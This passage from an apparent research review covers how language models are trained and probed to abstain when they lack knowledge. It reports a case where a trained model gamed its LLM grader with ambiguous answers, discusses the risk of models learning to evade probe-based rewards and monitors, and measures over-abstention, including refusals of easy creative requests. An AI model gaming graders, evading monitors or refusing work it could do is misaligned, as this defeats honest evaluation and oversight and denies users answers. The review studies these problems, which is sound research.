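But activations may not be necessary to find them. The researchers also tried sampling ten answers per question and keeping only the questions the model got right every time or wrong every time. This scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on NQ, recovering nearly half of the full method's gain over R-Tuning. It matched or beat a version of the method that used activations from after the model had written its answer (75.6 and 60.0). The gain also depends on how much data the filter keeps. When it kept half of the questions instead of a quarter, the TriviaQA score was 75.6, only 0.6 above R-Tuning.

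The trained model's tendency to abstain can also generalize to questions that nobody could answer. Qwen abstained on 94.5% of questions about invented entities after this training, compared with 78.2% after R-Tuning. On questions with false premises, it abstained about 67.5% of the time with either method.

No version of this training removed the trade-off between giving more right answers and giving fewer wrong ones. As An and colleagues increased the share of answer examples in a training set of 20,000, the model gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. The mix of examples therefore works much like a threshold that someone has to choose before training.

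### When abstaining pays

Fine-tuning on fixed targets trains the model to reproduce a given response to each question. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a higher reward for some than for others, so the reward determines when abstaining is worthwhile.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A guess with even a small chance of being right then beats abstaining. TruthRL, a method from 2025, instead gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns an average of

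$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1,$$

which is below zero when $p$ is less than 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.4 by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should abstain. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for a wrong answer instead of 1, the break-even point is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 3 makes answering worthwhile only above 75%.

*TIAR* (2026) objects that the TruthRL reward treats easy and hard questions alike. Its own reward for abstaining ranges from +1, when every attempt at the question fails, to −1, when every attempt succeeds. The break-even point is still a 50% success rate, but the model has a stronger incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, also bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model gets a question right, and lowers the reward if the model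 starts to refuse too much.

KARL uses a cruder estimate that it updates throughout training. For each question, the model writes eight responses. If at least one is correct, KARL treats the question as within the model's knowledge. A correct answer then earns +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1.

This rule sets a much lower bar for answering than TruthRL does. When the model's other seven responses all attempt an answer, an abstention earns +1 only if all seven are wrong. This happens with probability $(1-p)^7$, so the abstention's average reward is $2(1-p)^7-1$.

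| Chance of being right | Guess, under either reward | Abstain, TruthRL reward | Abstain, KARL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.80 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 30% | −0.40 | 0 | −0.84 |
| 60% | +0.20 | 0 | −1.00 |

Both rewards favour abstaining at 10% and answering at 60%. At 30%, TruthRL's reward favours abstaining and KARL's favours answering. KARL's break-even point is about 20% in this example, but it would be about 32% with four responses per question and 13% with sixteen. *REIN* (2026), which estimates the boundary in a similar way, also notes that the estimate depends on the model's current state, the number of samples and the sampling method, so it is not a true label of missing knowledge.

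These averages are only a rough guide to training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the GSM8K maths problems with different penalties for wrong answers. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering most of the problems on which abstaining would have scored higher. At four times that penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before training. Training changed the model's general willingness to answer more than it taught the model to judge whether each problem was worth the risk of a penalty.

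### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues found a related failure when they trained Llama with the TruthRL reward. With small batches, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

Their explanation lies in GRPO, the training method that both TruthRL and KARL use. It compares each response with the others to the same question. If response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

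$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model writes six wrong answers and two abstentions. The rewards are six times −1 and twice 0, with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The abstentions have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, so the model learns to abstain. Early in training, groups like this one far outnumber the groups that would teach it to answer instead of abstaining. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and nothing pulls the model back.

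Lowering the reward for abstaining, say from 0 to −0.9, would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation would produce exactly the same advantages. KARL's reward also gives the same advantages in this group, so KARL needs something else to avoid the problem.

KARL avoids it by training in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the KARL reward and the other half use a binary reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The model learns nothing from a group of only wrong answers and abstentions under the binary reward, because they all score 0. The first stage gives the model time to get better at answering. The second stage uses the KARL reward for every question and turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

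Both parts matter. On NQ, Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly after the full procedure but 36.0% when the first stage used the KARL reward throughout. When the first stage rewarded only right answers, the model stopped abstaining completely. The second stage could not restore abstention, because the model never abstained and so was never rewarded for it.

### What KARL gains and what it costs

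Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 NQ questions. The other three datasets below, including the biomedical questions in BioASQ, test whether the behaviour transfers. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | NQ | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain, no training | 39 / 6 / 55 | 72 / 1 / 27 | 56 / 0 / 44 | 82 / 0 / 18 |
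| R-Tuning | 25 / 57 / 18 | 55 / 36 / 9 | 28 / 66 / 7 | 10 / 88 / 2 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56 / 0 / 44 | 77 / 0 / 23 | 66 / 0 / 34 | 82 / 0 / 18 |
| TruthRL reward | 35 / 54 / 12 | 61 / 32 / 6 | 39 / 57 / 4 | 72 / 18 / 10 |
| KARL | 43 / 41 / 17 | 68 / 24 / 9 | 58 / 33 / 10 | 80 / 9 / 11 |

KARL did much better than R-Tuning overall. On NQ it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. On BioASQ and ARC-Challenge it gave more wrong answers, but also at least twice as many right ones. This is good evidence that rewards based on the model's current behaviour transfer better than fixed labels.

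Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL cut errors on NQ by 38.6 percentage points and raised right answers by 4.0 compared with the untrained model. This comparison hides the right answers lost to abstention, because the training also taught the model to answer better, as the results for a model rewarded only for right answers show. Compared with that model, KARL gave 13.6 fewer right answers and made 27.0 fewer errors per 100 questions, losing about one right answer for every two errors avoided. Withholding answers at random would have lost 1.3 right answers per error avoided. KARL is therefore selective, but it still withholds many right answers that the same model could have given.

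The comparison with TruthRL is less clear, because KARL's lower threshold for answering should produce more right answers and more errors whether or not it estimates the boundary better. For Qwen2.5 7B on NQ, right answers rose from 11.9% with the TruthRL reward to 26.3% with KARL, but errors also rose from 5.1% to 24.2%. Llama's results on BioASQ are more convincing, since right answers rose by about 19 points and errors by 5.5. Gao and colleagues ran both methods in one setup, so these figures are more useful for comparing them than the published ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that TruthRL's own results are not directly comparable with other experiments, since the data, training settings and method of judging answers all differ.

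The method also needs questions that the model can't answer. When Gao and colleagues trained only on questions that Llama usually got right, the model abstained on 0.5% of NQ questions.

They also found that the model exploited its grader. When another language model graded responses as right, wrong or abstentions, training produced ambiguous responses that the grader could count as right if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The researchers solved this by first checking for fixed abstention phrases and sending only the responses without them to the grader.

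### Using a probe as the reward

Such exploitation is a bigger worry when the reward comes from the model's own activations. A model could learn to produce text that scores well on a probe without becoming more accurate. Training might also make its errors undetectable to the probe, which would remove the signal that gates depend on.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, took this risk because checking facts is expensive. They trained Gemma 3 12B on long-answer prompts from Obeso and colleagues. One probe locates each checkable detail in a response, and another estimates whether it is false. When the second probe flags a detail, the system prompts the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct it. A retraction expresses uncertainty about the detail, so it works like an abstention on one claim.

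Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The researchers trained all four on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic. Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about \$3,800 and would have cost about \$344,000 with Gemini.

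The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. For every 100 false claims in the original model's responses, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | False claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors in ordinary writing | 10 |
| Seeing corrections and retractions makes it more careful in the rest of the response | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions fix errors directly | 13 |
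| Total | 58 |

Only the first line describes a model that works without a probe, so training the decision itself accounts for a small part of the headline figure. The full result also relies on generating 32 candidate interventions for each flagged detail and using the probes to choose one. The untrained Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted into the text. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the model, while it writes, which details are doubtful.

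Several checks suggest that the model did not merely learn to satisfy the probes. During training, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the trained model could influence its score only through the words it wrote, not by changing how it represented them. Gemini, which graded the final text without using the probes, found fewer errors as training went on. The share of errors that the model corrected was still rising at the last step. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many checkable claims per response as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's responses 50.9% of the time.

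The reward probes also worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, which suggests they can still be used as monitors after training. However, they caught only 56% of the false details in the version with inserted corrections, and about 15% of the details they flagged were true.

The main weakness is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the results. If Gemini accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes will learn to reward it and the evaluation will miss it. Prasad and colleagues audited examples by hand to reduce this risk. They also acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training. They found no visible sign of this after 360 steps with probes that read a frozen copy of the model, but that is little evidence about longer training or about probes that read the activations of the model being trained.

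### Removing what the model never knew

Ordinary fine-tuning may teach models to guess. If the training answers contain facts that the base model never learned, the model is trained to state things it doesn't know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore edited the training answers instead of adding a reward for abstaining.

The researchers split each answer into separate claims. For every claim that needed factual knowledge, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions received a supporting answer and no more than two received a contradicting one. The other model then rewrote the original answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left. About 79% of the factual claims remained. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 3,468 of the resulting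 examples.

UnknownBench tests the result with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones contain false premises in FalseQA and invented concepts in NEC, while those in RefuNQ are real search questions with invented things inserted. The false-abstention rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall. Each cell compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on the edited answers.

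| | Abstention precision | Abstention recall | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 83.1% → 74.0% | 56.6% → 64.1% | 12% → 23% |
| NEC | 79.0% → 71.4% | 43.9% → 66.3% | 12% → 27% |
| RefuNQ | 67.7% → 62.6% | 50.7% → 79.1% | 24% → 47% |

The edited answers made the model abstain on many more unanswerable questions, but also roughly doubled false abstentions. The gain outweighed the loss on NEC, where the model correctly abstained on 22 more of every 100 unanswerable questions and wrongly abstained on 15 more of every 100 answerable ones, but not on FalseQA, where the increases were about 8 and 11. Recognising a false premise partly requires reasoning, which may be why removing unknown facts helped less on FalseQA.

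Long answers show the same trade-off. In biographies of 500 people, the share of claims supported by the evidence rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the model refused 252 of the requests instead of 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. By these totals, it gave up about 2,500 supported claims to avoid about 7,000 unsupported ones. On a set of more varied subjects, it gave up 1,900 supported claims to avoid 1,300 unsupported ones. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following, mostly requests for creative writing that it could easily have attempted.

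Becker and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment to test whether training on unknown facts caused the guessing. They held the prompts and the number of refusal examples constant and changed only the share of factual claims that the base model knew. The model tuned on only known claims refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, while the model tuned on half known and half unknown claims refused 13. Both were trained on 302 refusals, so refusal examples alone taught the model little about when to refuse. This is strong evidence that training on unknown facts encourages guessing, at least in this model.

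### When the model can look things up

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This creates a problem for a model trained on its own knowledge boundary, because the documents may answer a question that the model can't answer from memory.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B with no documents, with ten irrelevant ones, and with one useful document among nine irrelevant ones. It compared R-Tuning with a method that includes irrelevant documents in the training prompts, so that the model learns to rely on its own knowledge when the documents don't help. False abstentions below are refusals of questions the model could have answered from memory. Overall accuracy counts right answers and warranted refusals.

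| | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One useful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| False abstentions: unmodified | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| False abstentions: R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| False abstentions: trained with irrelevant documents | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |
| Overall accuracy: unmodified | 42.7% | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| Overall accuracy: R-Tuning | 45.7% | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| Overall accuracy: trained with irrelevant documents | 48.7% | 62.0% | 78.7% |

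Irrelevant documents made even the unmodified model refuse about a third of the questions it could have answered, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that rate. Training with irrelevant documents lowered the rate to 27.0%, a modest improvement on the unmodified model. But when one document contained the answer, the retrained model was less accurate than the unmodified one, because it still refused questions it couldn't answer from memory. The last column understates the harm because Zhou and colleagues kept their original labels for what the model knew, so some refusals count as warranted even though the answer was in the prompt.

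An and colleagues' filtered method also loses many right answers when the supplied passages contain the answer. Without tuning, their model got 71.2% of such questions right and 28.8% wrong. The version that reads activations before the answer got 51.5% right and 9.2% wrong, losing about one right answer for each error it avoided. Fine-tuning on the probe's labels without the filter did much better, with 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong. The examples farthest from the boundary may teach the model a clear rule about its memory, but that rule works poorly when the model can read the answer in the passages.

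As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues put a gate back around the retrained model. The gate samples answers with and without the documents, compares how consistent each set is, and decides whether to rely on memory, use the documents or abstain. With ten irrelevant documents, this raised the overall accuracy of the model trained on such documents from 62.0% to 72.9% and cut its false abstentions from 27.0% to 17.6%. The researchers tested the gate in this setting as an idealised case, with thresholds tuned on separate questions.

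## The objection that activations track familiarity rather than truth

Gates, steering and fine-tuning on the knowledge boundary all assume that a model's activations differ when it lacks the answer. Sceptics accept that there is a difference but argue that activations mainly show whether the model has recalled something about the subject, and that what it recalls can be wrong.

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but the model strongly associates him with Chicago because texts often mention them together. Now suppose the same model gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a person it has learned nothing about. A probe that detects missing knowledge could catch the error about Johnston but would miss the one about Obama. Users are also less likely to notice the error about Obama, because it is a plausible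 and confident statement about someone well known.

### Two kinds of wrong answer

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They turned facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, into prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The other prompts asked for a mother, a spouse or a date of birth.

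They call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depends on what the model has learned about the subject, and an unassociated hallucination if it does not. To tell the two apart, they blocked attention to the tokens of the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If $P$ is the model's distribution over next tokens before the block and $Q$ the distribution after it, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

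$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

With only two possible answers, the divergence is 0.37 if the block lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1, but only 0.005 if the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Cheang and colleagues counted an error as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for the model's correct answers.

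Llama answered 3,506 of the 12,293 prompts correctly. It made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated. Associated errors made up a larger share of errors for well-known people. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For those with the most views, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three errors in ten were associated.

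### How similar the errors are to correct answers

Earlier research found that models recall a fact in three steps. Early layers add information about the subject at the tokens of its name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token of the prompt, and later layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step in turn. Associated errors and correct answers depended on the same steps to a similar degree, while unassociated errors depended much less on any of them.

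Part of this result follows from the labels, since the researchers had already used the attention step to sort the errors. The other two steps aren't fully independent confirmation either, although the researchers present them that way. Information at the subject's tokens can reach the answer only through attention, so an answer that depends on either that information or attention will tend to depend on both.

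They also found that at layer 25 of Llama's 32, the last-token activations for pairs of correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. The average was the same for associated errors but about 0.5 for unassociated errors. This is probably because little information about the subject reaches the last token in unassociated errors, so the activations mostly reflect the wording that the prompts share.

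A silhouette score measures how well two groups form separate clusters, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.40 for unassociated errors and correct answers, but 0.002 for associated errors and correct answers. The activations could still contain information about correctness in the second case, because the score depends on distances across all of the vector's entries and can miss a difference along a single direction. A probe is the better test because it is trained to find such a direction.

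### Detecting each kind

For each kind of error, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of that kind. They also tried several signals that do not use activations. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers in Llama.

| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
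| Probe on the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The results for Mistral were similar, with the final-token probe scoring 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. The probes did poorly on associated errors even though they had been trained on such errors. When the training set mixed the two kinds, detection of unassociated errors also fell, from about 0.9 to 0.8.

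At a threshold of 0.5, Llama's final-token probe for associated errors caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers. The probe for unassociated errors caught 87% and wrongly flagged 7.5%. Given the numbers of answers in this study, the first probe would withhold 1.3 correct answers for every associated error it caught, compared with 2.5 if answers were withheld at random. The second would withhold 0.04 for every unassociated error it caught, compared with 0.5 at random.

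An AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is still above chance. The activations therefore contain some information about whether a recalled answer is right, but too little for a practical gate.

### Training the model to abstain on each kind

Fine-tuning could in principle use a weak signal better than a probe does. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama to abstain on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, and another to abstain on 1,000 that had produced associated errors. They also trained both copies to give Llama's original answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. The table shows how often each copy abstained on 200 new questions of each kind.

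| Trained to abstain on | New unassociated cases | New associated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% |

The copy trained on unassociated errors also abstained on 29.5% of questions that Llama had originally answered correctly, so it was no more likely to abstain on an associated error than on a correct answer. This matters for methods such as R-Tuning, because the model may learn mostly from unassociated errors, which are more common and easier to recognise.

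The second row is harder to interpret. Training on associated errors had little effect even on new associated cases, which fits the finding that the activations for these errors overlap with those for correct answers. But the training was light, using small adapters and one pass through 2,000 examples. The experiment is good evidence that abstention learned from unassociated errors does not transfer to associated ones, but weaker evidence that no training could teach a model to recognise associated errors.

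### Creating misleading associations on purpose

Cheang and colleagues sorted naturally occurring errors, so the two kinds could differ in other ways, such as the popularity of the subject. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the associations directly. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and trained small language models from scratch on some of the profiles. A person's surname determined the associated attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise they picked the attribute at random.

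When $\rho=0$, surnames provide no information, and some methods detected made-up answers well. As $\rho$ rose toward 0.9, detection became much worse for probes on the activations and for measures of the model's confidence. The same pattern appeared in SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, when it was trained on invented profiles. Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at high $\rho$, and models with 1 billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

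This is strong evidence that misleading associations cause detection to fail, because the researchers changed only the strength of the association. But a guess based on the surname is usually right when $\rho$ is 0.9, so some of the model's confidence is justified, and the difficulty is finding the cases where the guess is wrong.

Wang and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simplified model. Each case has a label of +1 or −1. In one region, the label is almost always +1, with 1% exceptions, so the best prediction there is

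$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-1)=0.98 .$$

In another region the labels are random, so the best prediction is 0. The size of the prediction serves as the model's confidence. The theorem covers certain models that fit all their training examples and still generalise well. With enough data, their predictions approach 0.98 throughout the first region, even for unseen cases. Any fixed confidence threshold below 0.98 will therefore accept these predictions, including the 1% that are wrong.

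The proof concerns kernel regression, a method that approximates very wide neural networks, so it applies to language models only by analogy. It shows that confidence cannot distinguish a remembered fact from a good guess. It does not show that confident answers are usually wrong, since it describes a region where 99% of confident guesses are right.

For evidence from ordinary models, Wang and colleagues turned to the hard factual questions in SimpleQA. They estimated how strongly a question and the model's answer were associated by looking up the names in both on Wikipedia:

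$$J=\frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention either}} .$$

If one name appears in 40 articles, another in 60, and 20 articles mention both, $J$ is 20/80, or 0.25. GPT-5 and three open models were more confident, and repeated the same answer more often, when this overlap was higher. In two of the open models, where the researchers could also test probes, every detection method became worse as the overlap rose. Most were barely better than chance on the 20% of questions with the highest overlap. These are only correlations, but they match the controlled experiment.

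### Steering and confident errors

A model often repeats an associated error when sampled again, so many of these errors are also confident errors. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested how steering affects confident and uncertain errors. They asked three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, a dataset about films, books, people and places, and told the models to say "I don't know" if necessary. Each model gave one main answer, choosing the most likely token at each step, and five sampled answers.

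They put a wrong main answer in the "knowledge-available" group if at least one of the five samples was correct. If none was, they called the error uncertain when it appeared in at most two samples and confident when it appeared in at least four. They excluded errors that appeared in exactly three.

| Number of questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 845 | 472 | 644 |
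| Knowledge-available errors | 71 | 33 | 35 |
| Uncertain errors | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| Confident errors | 259 | 83 | 576 |

The models abstained on most of the remaining questions. In Llama and Gemma, confident errors outnumbered uncertain ones.

Sadeghi and Becker trained a probe to predict, before the model answered, whether any of the six answers would be correct. They compared the probe with first-token entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one token to begin its answer and can be computed without access to the activations.

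The probe was better than entropy at identifying questions the model could produce a correct answer to. Among questions where the main response was an error or an abstention, the probe's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.37 higher. Among errors alone, it was higher by 0.13 in Llama and 0.17 in Gemma but no higher in Qwen, and it was only 0.61 to 0.64.

Entropy separated uncertain errors from confident ones better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87 compared with 0.59 to 0.71. The difference was statistically significant in Llama and Gemma. Some of this advantage comes from the definitions, because a model that strongly favours one first token will usually repeat the same answer. The probe was also trained on a different distinction.

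The researchers then steered each model with the difference between its average activations on questions where none of the six answers was correct and on questions where at least one was. They chose a steering strength that barely changed the models' predictions on unrelated text. For comparison, they also steered with a random vector that changed those predictions equally little. The table gives the increase in abstention in percentage points.

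| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random vector | 7 | 9 | 1 |

Steering turned many uncertain errors into abstentions, but it affected confident errors about as little as right answers. Stronger steering did not solve this, since at the highest strength Llama's abstention rate rose by 40 points on confident errors and 33 points on right answers.

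This supports the sceptics, but the way Sadeghi and Becker built the vector limits what the result can show. The model had already abstained on between 68% and 92% of the questions for which it gave no correct answer. The vector therefore mostly separates questions the model declines from questions it answers correctly. They did not try a vector based only on wrong answers, which might have a larger effect on confident errors.

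They also tried steering the model only on questions that the probe flagged. In Llama, this cut the number of right answers lost from 63 to 21, but it also cut the rise in abstention on uncertain errors from 44 to 29 points. When they chose the questions by entropy instead, Llama lost 29 right answers and abstention on uncertain errors rose by 40 points. The probe did slightly better than entropy in Qwen, and the two were almost equal in Gemma. Activations therefore had no consistent advantage over the model's output probabilities for choosing which questions to steer on.

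### The case for using the signal anyway

The sceptics' own results show that the signal is useful for questions about things the model has never learned. If a gate removed all of Llama's unassociated errors in Cheang and colleagues' data and nothing else, the accuracy of the remaining answers would rise from 29% to 71%. The objection also does not directly apply to questions that omit a necessary detail or rest on a passage that lacks the answer. Wagner's probes identified unanswerable questions very well on one benchmark, though partly because of how the questions were worded.

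With such a gate, 29% of accepted answers would still be wrong, and users might trust those answers more because they had passed a check. Developers who use the signal this way should describe it as a test for missing knowledge, not of accuracy.

There is also evidence against the stronger claim that activations show only familiarity. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first found trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then changed the prompt, for example by adding a persona or an instruction to be accurate, and the three models tested got 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

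A probe on the last token of the answer could distinguish these errors from correct answers. When the researchers trained it on one type of prompt and tested it on another, it performed within 5% of a probe trained on the second type. Since the model had shown it could answer all of these questions, familiarity with the subject is unlikely to explain the difference. But the questions the model later got wrong may have been ones it had learned less firmly, and the probe could be detecting that.

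Simhi and colleagues also steered the models toward correct answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had previously answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they had never answered correctly. When a model has the right answer stored, helping it retrieve that answer may therefore be better than making it abstain.

Simhi and colleagues report that existing methods do disproportionately badly on confident errors, even when the model has the right answer stored, and that a probe trained on such errors improves on those methods by only 1% to 5%. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that the same confident errors recur across settings and that existing remedies have limited effect on them.

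Both sets of results may be right, because they concern different errors. Simhi and colleagues studied questions for which the model had stored the correct answer, so its activations could reflect a conflict between that answer and the one it gave. Cheang and colleagues did not check whether their models could produce the correct answer. For many associated errors, the model may have stored only the misleading association, so there would be no correct answer for its output to conflict with.

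The probes also used activations from different tokens. Simhi and colleagues' probe and Obeso and colleagues' token-level probes used activations from the answer itself, while Cheang and colleagues studied the point at which the model begins to answer. Obeso and colleagues' probes detected false names and dates, which is further evidence that probes can detect errors on answerable questions. But they did not report results separately for associated errors, so their probes may have detected mainly the other errors, which are easier to detect.

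### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would compare right and wrong answers about the same well-known people. For each person, researchers would pair a question the model answers correctly with one it answers incorrectly, for example when it names the person's father correctly but the spouse incorrectly. They would keep only pairs in which both answers depend on the subject to a similar degree, have similar probabilities and recur equally often across samples. The model's familiarity with the person could not then explain a difference in activations between the two answers.

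The researchers would also need to know whether the model could ever produce the correct answer. Five samples are too few to tell. If the correct answer has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, five samples would miss it 77% of the time, and thirty would miss it 21% of the time. After training a probe on some people and types of fact, the researchers should test it on new ones. They should also compare it with a classifier that uses only the words, since such a classifier matched the early probe in Kirin's comparison of answers to the same question.

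If the sceptics are right, the probe will score close to chance on all of these pairs. If it does well only on pairs where the model can sometimes produce the correct answer, then activations can reveal a conflict with stored knowledge, but catching the other confident errors will require an outside source, such as a web search. If it does well on both groups, the objection is wrong, at least for this kind of fact.

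## Whether the signal still works on new kinds of question

Most results so far come from test questions much like the ones the researchers used to fit the probe, find the direction or train the model, but a deployed system has to handle whatever its users ask. Nguyen and colleagues' circuit classifier improved on the models' own decisions on two new datasets, but both resembled its training data.

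The signal can fail on new kinds of question in two ways. The scores may no longer rank unanswerable questions above answerable ones, in which case no threshold will help. Or the ranking may hold while all the scores shift up or down, in which case a new threshold fixes the problem. Only the first failure lowers AUROC, but both can lower accuracy at the old threshold.

### One judgment, learned in three ways

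*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tests three methods of judging whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question, trying each on datasets it had not learned from. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the datasets were SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, and the curated and full versions of MuSiQue. Each dataset supplied 2,000 questions for learning and 2,000 for testing, half of them unanswerable. The prompt always included the passage and the question, and told the model to reply "1" if the passage was sufficient and "2" if it was not.

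One method used the usual direction, the difference between two average activations. To choose the layer, the researchers added the direction at each layer in turn, measured how much this favoured the reply "2", and took the layer where the effect rose most sharply. Like Lavi and colleagues, they chose a direction for its effect on the model's behaviour.

Another method was a trained edit, a small neural network that changes the activations at three layers and five places in the prompt. It replaces the residual stream vector $\mathbf{r}$ with

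$$\mathbf{r}'=\mathbf{r}+a\,\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert\,\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{r}),$$

where the network computes both the unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ and the strength $a$ from $\mathbf{r}$. The added vector therefore depends on the input, unlike in plain steering. (Luo and colleagues call this network a probe, although it changes the activations instead of reading them.) The remaining method fine-tuned the model with a LoRA adapter. For comparison, the researchers also asked the unmodified model and took whichever reply it scored higher.

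The table gives the percentage of correct judgments. "Own" means the method learned from the dataset in that row, and "others" is the average when it learned from each of the other three.

| | Asking | Direction: own / others | Trained edit: own / others | LoRA: own / others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 85.6 | 85.6 / 84.6 | 85.4 / 72.7 | 89.2 / 73.3 |
| RepLiQA | 87.0 | 95.2 / 90.4 | 97.5 / 75.9 | 99.7 / 73.9 |
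| MuSiQue, curated | 58.9 | 79.3 / 76.2 | 84.7 / 65.4 | 94.2 / 71.0 |
| MuSiQue, full | 53.5 | 70.0 / 69.3 | 69.4 / 57.3 | 81.6 / 57.5 |
| Mean | 71.3 | 82.5 / 80.2 | 84.2 / 67.8 | 91.2 / 68.9 |

LoRA was the best method on every dataset it was trained on, but it lost about 22 points when tested on a different one. The trained edit lost 16.4 points and the direction only 2.3. On datasets they weren't trained on, both trained methods did worse on average than simply asking the model.

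The results behind the averages vary widely between datasets. Most of the direction's advantage over asking comes from MuSiQue, where the unmodified model did little better than guessing. On SQuAD, a direction from another dataset was a point worse than asking. The trained methods also beat asking on MuSiQue but were 11 to 13 points worse on SQuAD and RepLiQA. Training on one dataset had made the model worse at a judgment it could already make well on others.

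Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mistral 7B and two smaller Qwen models. Across all four models, the direction lost 2.1 to 3.4 points and the trained methods lost 13.5 to 24.6. This was an easy test of transfer, which makes the trained methods' losses more worrying and the direction's success less impressive. Every question had the same possible flaw, a passage without the answer, and two of the datasets were versions of the same dataset.

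### Why the trained methods lost more

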